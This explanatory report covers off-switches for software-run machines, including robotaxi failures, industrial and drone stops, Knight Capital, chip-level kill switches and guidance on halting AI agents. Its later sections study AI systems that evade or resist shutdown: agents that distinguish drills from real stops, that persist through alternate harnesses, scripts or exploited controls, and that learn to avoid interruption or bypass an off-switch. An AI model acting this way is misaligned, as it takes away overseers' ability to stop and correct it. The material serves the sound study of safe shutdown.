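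Reaching a safer stopping place requires more of the car's systems to work, so the most serious faults leave it stopped in the most dangerous places. This matters more on faster roads. Suppose a car stops in its lane, and the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 27 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour on a side street, and 97 metres from 80 kilometres per hour on a ring road. A car on the ring road should therefore try to reach the edge if its sensors can still show that the next lane is clear. A car on the side street has much less reason to risk the manoeuvre.

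### Who else can step in

A passenger in a Waymo taxi can press a button to ask the car to pull over. The software then searches for a suitable place, steers there and stops. Because the software controls where and when the car stops, the button does not protect against faults in how the software detects the road.

Remote assistance usually starts with the car:

1. The software meets a situation it cannot resolve with enough confidence, and the car slows or stops.
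2. The car sends a question to the control room, with pictures from its cameras.
3. A member of staff answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software uses the answer to plan its next move, and continues to do the driving.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the network. If the link adds half a second of delay, a car at 10 metres per second travels five metres further before it responds, and if the link breaks, the car has no driver. A broken link does less harm when remote staff only advise the car, because the car can stay where it is. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's staff advise the car and do not take control. The common industry term "teleoperation" covers both arrangements.

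A fleet stop is gradual. The company stops taking bookings, lets cars finish their trips where possible, and tells them to park or return to a depot. If every car halted on command, some would stop in junctions. A command that reaches the whole fleet would also be useful to an attacker.

Emergency responders can speak to control room staff through the car or by telephone and ask them to move the car or keep it still. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which retells Fast Company magazine's review of city records, reports that police in Austin have learned to knock on an empty car's window to make it contact support.

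### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

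The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward to find a better stopping place and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is an appendix to the Quinn Emanuel report, attributed this movement mainly to the collision software, which misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that the software used could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact like this one, but to pull over after a side impact.

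The map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The car was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, and with a correct map it would probably have stayed still despite the first error.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. Like the isolation valves at Fukushima, the car entered the state its designers had chosen for a different accident. The dragging ended only because the pedestrian's body resisted the movement and one wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. A monitor treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

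Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". They could not have stopped it from setting off, since no person can respond in a twentieth of a second. About eight minutes after the crash, firefighters and police used the voice link to ask the staff to keep the car in place.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Waiting would have delayed traffic very little in this case, and the staff had already seen on video that the car had hit someone. He also thinks a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

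It is less certain whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that it might not have, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman uses one of Exponent's own calculations to show that braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have been enough. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 4.2 metres, leaving just under 0.3 seconds to react, which a computer might manage but a human driver would not.

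In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said an update would have kept the car stationary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not told officials about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play them the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, without pointing out what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. Cruise paid for both investigations, and Koopman recommends assuming that they put the company in the best possible light.

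NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, also looked at how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), it analysed 2,759 incident reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. It closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had stopped operating.

### The San Francisco power cut

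Waiting for a person can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up.

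ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA, gives a similar number for stalled robotaxis. This is probably a mistake, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 800. Many cars must therefore have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

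A simple model shows how a remote team that copes easily on most days can fail so badly. Suppose there are *N* cars, each drives for *Z* minutes between questions, and the staff can answer *X* questions a minute altogether. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average stop in minutes is

*R = N/X − Z*

In an invented example, a company has 800 driverless cars and 20 staff who can each answer two requests for help a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every two hours, and three or four staff could handle them all. In a blackout each car drives for only ten minutes between requests. The 20 staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes on average (800/40) and spends ten of those minutes stopped. Half the fleet is therefore standing still at any moment. The company would need 38 staff to prevent a queue.

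The power cut was therefore a common-cause failure. Each car had a sensible fallback, but they all relied on the same staff. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach them. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff deal with each car separately, they may clear one to move while another is still blocking it.

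Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timing supports him. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), an account based on the mayor's text messages, reports that Waymo was still serving the city at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote to its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the mayor did not get a clear answer about the fleet until 8:24 p.m. GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing that the power company had been too optimistic about when power would return.

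Waymo has since said it will give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for responders. In the model, if each car sends a quarter as many requests, the whole fleet needs only ten staff, so reducing requests is cheaper than hiring. But Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution, and removing them returns the decision to the software. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although Waymo did not disclose how many depended on a person's answer.

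### Standstills in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger elsewhere read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and left. The police reported no injuries.

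Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a San Francisco park, after the fireworks on 4 July, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to wait for a tow. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that another drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A car with an empty battery cannot move on command, so a company that expects a long jam has to withdraw its cars early.

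Waymo did this, at least in part, when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It reduced the fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two cars that got stuck, one of which blocked a flooded junction. The day before, state regulators had barred the company's cars from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to the local outlet Focal News (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026).

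### What the rules require

California has the most specific rules on stopping and clearing driverless cars. Its regulations already required companies to keep a communication link with each car and to give responders a plan for contacting remote staff, switching off the automated driving and moving the vehicle. From 1 July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, also requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. Under the same law, emergency officials may send a company an electronic order to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

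The two-minute limit applies to when the company must instruct its cars to leave, not to when the cars must be gone. During the power cut, such an order could have kept more cars from entering the dark streets, but it would not have freed cars that were waiting for an answer or stuck behind another robotaxi.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, covers cars with or without a driver. If the system cannot continue and nobody on board can take over, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer must justify its approach in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. This suits vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but a safety case covers only the situations its writers think of, and Cruise's staff described the events of its crash as an "insane hypothetical".

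Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is responsible. A car travelling with nobody in charge on board must have a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Ministers will set the detailed duties in regulations, and the government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. An operator with too few remote staff to handle a power cut could then risk losing its licence.

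The United States has no federal standard for how a driverless car should stop. NHTSA can act against a defect, as it did with Cruise, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to regulate remote operations directly. She told Reuters that companies should have back-up remote operations for a catastrophic failure (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). In the example of 800 cars, this would mean having 38 people available, though three or four are enough on an ordinary day.

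## Building an off-switch for a machine run by software

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars had to reach remote staff through a mobile network that was failing. An off-switch that relies on such a link can fail in the same way, so its designer has to decide where in the machine the switch acts and what must still be working when somebody uses it.

### Where the switch can act

A machine run by software can be stopped at several points between the program that makes the decisions and the supply that powers it:

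| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What it leaves running | Whether it depends on the software it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Decisions by that copy of the program | Other copies, commands already sent, and sometimes a motor still following its last order | Yes, if the program has to close itself; less so if the operating system closes it |
| Account permissions | New actions through those accounts | The program, its other accounts, and requests that other systems have already accepted | No, unless the program can manage the accounts |
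| Network link | New messages in and out | The program on the machine, and work already passed to other systems | No, if separate equipment cuts the link |
| Actuator power | Powered movement | The computer, and anything moving under momentum or gravity | No, if the switch is wired directly to a relay |
| Mains power | Everything that runs only on that supply | Batteries, stored energy and copies elsewhere | No |

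The best emergency stop for a warehouse robot is usually a button that cuts power to the motors. It works even if the program has crashed, and it leaves the computer on to report where the robot is and what went wrong. Cutting the mains would do nothing to a robot running on its battery. Closing the program could leave the wheels turning if the motor controller keeps following the last speed command it received.

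Software that trades shares or sends emails has no motors, so its operator has to stop it through the program, its accounts or its network link. Stopping it does not recall orders or emails already sent.

### Stop commands and heartbeats

A stop command can reach the machine only over a working link. A heartbeat is a signal that a control station sends at regular intervals while the machine is allowed to keep running. The machine stops when the signal no longer arrives, so a broken link also stops it. The handheld controls of industrial robots use the same principle, with a switch that the operator must hold halfway down. The robot stops if the operator lets go or clenches the switch in alarm.

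The drawback of a heartbeat is that lost signals can cause false stops. Suppose a station sends a signal every 100 milliseconds, which is 36,000 an hour, and the link loses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the machine stops after *k* misses in a row, the number of false stops an hour is about

*F = 36,000 × pᵏ*

With a loss rate of 1 per cent and a machine moving at 2 metres per second, this gives:

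| Misses before stopping | False stops | Longest wait after the last signal | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 3.6 an hour | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 1 in 28 hours | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
| 5 | 1 in 32 years | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |

Waiting for five misses instead of two almost eliminates false stops, but the machine travels another 0.6 metres before it starts to brake. The trade-off is worthwhile in an open yard but not where people work within a metre of the machine.

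This calculation fails for real radio links, which tend to lose signals in bursts. A robot that drives behind a metal rack may lose every signal until it comes out again. Suppose the link still loses 1 per cent of its signals, or 360 an hour, but in 36 outages of ten signals each. Each outage is long enough to stop the machine whether it waits for two misses or five, so it makes 36 false stops an hour either way. For the five-miss rule, this is ten million times the rate in the table. To avoid these false stops, the machine would have to wait for 11 misses, and it would travel 2.2 metres in that time.

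An engineer needs to measure how long radio outages last at the site, since the average loss rate doesn't show this. Better radio coverage would help, and so would slowing the robot after the first few missed messages. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels only 0.55 metres during a 1.1-second wait.

Bursts of losses also make a stop command less reliable. If losses were independent, a command repeated five times would fail to arrive only once in ten billion attempts, but during an outage all five copies are lost. A station can use both a stop command, which stops the machine quickly while the link works, and a heartbeat, whose absence stops the machine if the link fails.

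A heartbeat shows only that the sender and the link are working, so the person at the control station may still be asleep. The circuit that counts missed heartbeats should be separate from the machine's main software, like a reactor's manual trip.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A wheeled robot can usually come to rest safely without power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its joints. If the joints lock and the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). If the joints go limp, the robot crumples and falls more slowly, but it could still injure someone beside it or on the stairs below.

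Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, gives developers two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other, a category 1 stop, lets the robot settle on the ground first, which requires the balancing software to be working. If that software has failed, only the immediate cut is left. The device that holds the emergency stop must also send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to keep the motors on.

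ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires them to have an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which safety equipment such as a light curtain can trigger. The 2025 edition also covers cyber-security where an attack could affect safety. The standard has long required a robot to stop if it loses contact with a wireless handheld control, and not to restart by itself when the link returns. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources and includes similar ones, such as a robot entering a safe mode when it fails and a person authorising the restart.

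These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor better than a robot that has to balance. In 2025 ISO was preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

A drone has even fewer safe fallbacks. If its motors stop at a height of 60 metres, it hits the ground after about 3.5 seconds at 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Drone makers therefore design drones to start a lost-link procedure when the signal is lost, instead of cutting the motors. The drone may hover while it tries to reconnect, then fly back to its take-off point or land where it is. European rules require many drones to have a predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight with less danger to others.

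The lost-link procedure relies on the flight computer and often on satellite navigation, so it can't help if those have failed. The last resort is flight termination, which forces the drone down even though this will probably destroy it. For one class of heavier drone, C5, European rules require a termination system that is independent of the automatic flight controls and reduces the force of the impact, for example with a parachute. The pilot still has to judge whether the ground below is clear.

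Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that the pilot of a 95-kilogram racing drone lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England on 4 July 2019. The pilot pressed the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. It fell when its battery ran out and landed about 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. The investigators found that the builders had not designed, built or tested the drone to any recognisable engineering standard.

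A machine on the ground may also need something to take over when it stops. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that cities test a fallback for each automated system before they use it. For traffic lights that adapt to demand, the fallback is a fixed timing plan that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. Without a fallback, switching off the adaptive controller would leave junctions dark, like those in San Francisco. In Mushkani's simulation, switching to the fixed plan cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 seconds to 56 and added six seconds to the average vehicle delay. The data were synthetic, so a real city would get different figures.

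### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital needed to stop a program and made the problem worse by removing code. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the stock exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code on them for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. A flag, or marker, in an order activated the new code. The same flag had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers.

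A technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody checked. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran old code called Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent order. Power Peg had once included a function that counted the shares and stopped the orders. Knight disconnected this stop seven years earlier, when it moved the function in 2005, and never retested the code afterwards, according to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

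Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and those servers now ran Power Peg as well. Rolling back a bad update is common and usually sensible, but here the previous version contained the fault.

The router ran for about 45 minutes and made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders, involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

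Cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have stopped new orders without anyone having to understand the cause. It would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and Knight would still have held the shares it had bought by mistake. By the end, Knight had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Most of the harm came from these positions, so stopping the orders within the first few minutes would have helped far more than stopping them later.

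Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for handling such an incident, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards. One lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, is that a trading firm needs controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A limit on the total value of orders, enforced outside the router, could have halted Knight's system in seconds and given its staff time to find the missing code.

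### When the switch itself is the hazard

An off-switch that always works can still cause an accident if it operates at the wrong time. On 12 June 2025, Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

Each engine on a 787 has a fuel control switch with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. Pilots use it to start the engine and to shut it down, including after a fire. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave this sequence in its preliminary report of July 2025, with times in UTC:

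| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 08:08:42 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards, the two switches move from RUN to CUTOFF, about one second apart, and both engines begin to lose speed. |
| 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 moves back to RUN. |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 moves back to RUN. |
| 08:09:05 | A pilot transmits a Mayday call. |
| 08:09:11 | The flight recording ends. |

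On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the second pilot replies that he did not. The report does not identify which pilot was speaking or establish why the switches moved. Both engines relit, and engine 1 had begun to recover, but engine 2 was still losing speed.

The report also mentions a 2018 safety bulletin from the American regulator, the FAA. Some operators of Boeing 737s had found fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787's switches had a similar design. The FAA did not consider this an unsafe condition and only recommended inspections, which Air India had not carried out. The report does not link the bulletin to the crash, and it made no recommendations at that stage to operators of the 787 or its engines.

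The fuel supply can stop within a second, but the thrust takes much longer to return. A designer who makes a stop quick to use must therefore also consider how long a restart takes and whether the machine can survive that long.

Anyone who gains control of the link to a remote off-switch can use it. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnosis, including the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

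Ruter reported a capability and did not claim that anybody had used it to stop a bus. Remote updates also have a legitimate purpose, because they can correct a safety fault without bringing hundreds of vehicles to a workshop.

Authentication, which means checking who sent a command, reduces the risk of someone misusing the link. A bus can require a digital signature on each command and reject any message it has already received, so that an attacker can't record a valid command and replay it. These checks stop outsiders, but not the manufacturer or a thief who has stolen its signing key. If the bus also required a signature from the bus company, neither the manufacturer nor the thief could act alone.

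Local control limits what a remote command can do, even a valid one. Ruter said it could disconnect the Yutong bus from the internet by removing its SIM card, and it planned to delay incoming updates until it had inspected them. It also wanted stricter security requirements for future bus purchases. A manufacturer could also make the bus accept a remote shutdown only when parked. This would protect passengers on a motorway, but police couldn't remotely stop a stolen bus while it was moving.

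It makes sense to let anyone stop a conveyor belt, because a false stop does little harm, but to restrict who may restart it. A moving bus needs tighter control over both stopping and restarting.

### Off-switches inside AI chips

Advanced AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, and some researchers want to build an off-switch into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) as the most detailed design. It targets people who steal chips or divert them to places where a government can't physically switch them off.

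Petrie rejects a stop command because a thief could put the chips in a shielded room without an internet connection. His design uses something closer to a heartbeat. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A block would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its operation is disabled.
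2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when none are left.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas an attacker in computer security usually needs only one weakness. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

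But thousands of identical blocks would be exposed to common-cause failure, since a single flaw in the signature method could unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. A stolen signing key would also defeat the whole system, so he proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

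The opposite failure is that legitimate chips stop working. They run out of allowance if the connection to the authoriser breaks, and they stop permanently if an attacker destroys every copy of the keys. Petrie recommends distributed backups of the keys, and licences that last for days to leave time to restore the connection or even carry new licences by hand.

This is the trade-off between missed heartbeats and false stops on a much longer timescale. A chip with two days of allowance can keep running for two days after the authoriser refuses to renew it. Since the allowance counts operations, a chip running at half speed would last twice as long. That delay is acceptable for a stolen chip that would otherwise work for years, but far too long for an AI agent that is already breaking into a computer network.

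*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. Petrie himself expects that chip makers will need years to design the blocks and replace older chips, and he warns that a defect in the blocks could stop authorised work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how to protect an off-switch system from human hackers and a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down others.

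Cloud companies already have a simpler control: suspending a customer's account. This works quickly but does not affect chips on the customer's own premises, and a suspended customer may find another supplier in a country with looser rules.

### Stopping an AI agent

Software called a harness connects an AI agent's model to its tools and accounts, and it often runs in a different place from the model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if one company cut off its model, the harness could switch to another company's and carry on. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stopped. That may be true of an agent whose owner wants it to survive and has spread copies across many computers. A business can stop its own agent much more easily, because it controls the harness and most of the accounts.

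The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on securing AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Its central demand, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that, besides ending the agent's process, an organisation may need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

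Using several of these stops together is safer than relying on one. If staff end only the process, a scheduled task may start it again with the same passwords. If they cut only the connection to the model, a script the agent has already written can keep running. Blocking network access contains both the restarted process and the script, provided the agent cannot change the block. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

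Much of the advice is about preparing before anything goes wrong. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access without locking out colleagues or other software. It should have only the permissions it needs, and its credentials (passwords and access keys, for example) should expire as soon as is practical. Short-lived credentials also act as a slow heartbeat. If staff fail to revoke a key that expires after an hour, the agent still loses that access within the hour, unless it can renew the key itself. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, an intermediary that adds credentials to the agent's requests without revealing them to the agent. The agent then can't copy a key and use it elsewhere, and staff can close the proxy to cut off its access to every account it reaches that way.

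People still have to notice the problem in time. Agents can act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which covers earlier advice from the NCSC and its partners in four other countries. The August advice suggests running agents in office hours at first, when more staff are watching. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing by default is sensible because the activity then stops even if nobody answers the alert. But 30 minutes is two-thirds of the time that Knight Capital's router ran, so an agent that can move money also needs automatic limits.

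Gulf News also points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent or correct the customer records it has changed. Staff have to check which transactions are pending and repair the records before they restart the agent.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an organisation gives agents access to its systems. Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer use its accounts. This is a better test than asking the agent whether it has stopped or checking a dashboard for a closed process. The article also recommends running the drill on groups of agents that work together, because an agent that has lost its own access might still act through another that has kept it.

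## AI systems that could avoid or resist being stopped

A drill could have exposed the worn breakers at Salem, because a faulty latch sticks in a test as well as in an emergency. An AI agent may be able to tell a test from a real shutdown and behave differently in each, so a drill reveals less about it.

Reactors, aircraft and conveyor belts can fail to stop, but they have no model of their own off-switch. An AI system that pursues a goal may treat a stop as an obstacle, because it can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can treat a stop this way without fearing death if it has a goal and enough information to predict what the switch would do.

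Much existing software has no information about people switching it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. MuZero also has no means of preventing people from switching it off, so whether it stops depends only on them. An agent that can use the web and communicate with people may have both that information and a means of preventing shutdown.

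### How a machine can learn to avoid interruption

A machine can also learn to avoid being shut down without knowing what an off-switch is. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that its designers assign to each result. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time each job takes, the average reward for going outside is 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

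Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating a system for interruptions. In the warehouse example, an extra reward of 1 for each shutdown would exactly replace the reward the robot missed. If the extra reward were any higher, the robot would learn to seek out rain to get shut down.

The 2016 paper instead builds the interruption into the robot. When someone presses the button, the robot's own program switches to a fixed set of actions, such as standing still. The effect on learning then depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each step they move the estimate towards

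*reward just received + γ × value of the next action*

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

Outside the warehouse, the best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning assigns that value to going outside even when the button has forced the robot to stop, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its estimate, which falls towards 0.5, so the robot stays inside. These figures leave out the discount factor γ. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that even after many interruptions it tends towards the behaviour that would be best if there were none. A simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

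The proof requires the robot to keep exploring, which a button that always worked could prevent. In one schedule in the paper, the button works with probability 1 − *c*/log *t* at step *t*, where the designer chooses *c* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but slows exploration. The proof also assumes that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so it does not cover accidents the robot cannot undo.

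Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward, but people need an off-switch most when the reward is wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to benefit a person but does not know exactly what would benefit her. The robot can take an action immediately and bypass the off-switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

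Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to her because her choice gives it information it lacks. A lightning strike could also stop the robot but would carry no such information, so the robot would gain nothing by risking one.

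If she judges wrongly with chance *e*, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones:

*value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If her decisions are no better than chance, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by bypassing her.

The robot's own certainty matters as much as her judgement. If it puts the chance of a good result at *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so for any *p* above one half it waits only while *e* is below 1 − *p*:

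| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is right will bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions, whether or not its confidence is justified. Two later papers, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), both conclude that certainty is dangerous when the person can make mistakes. The 2025 paper proves that, in this case, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain.

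Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise:

*e = 1 / (1 + exp(stakes / β))*

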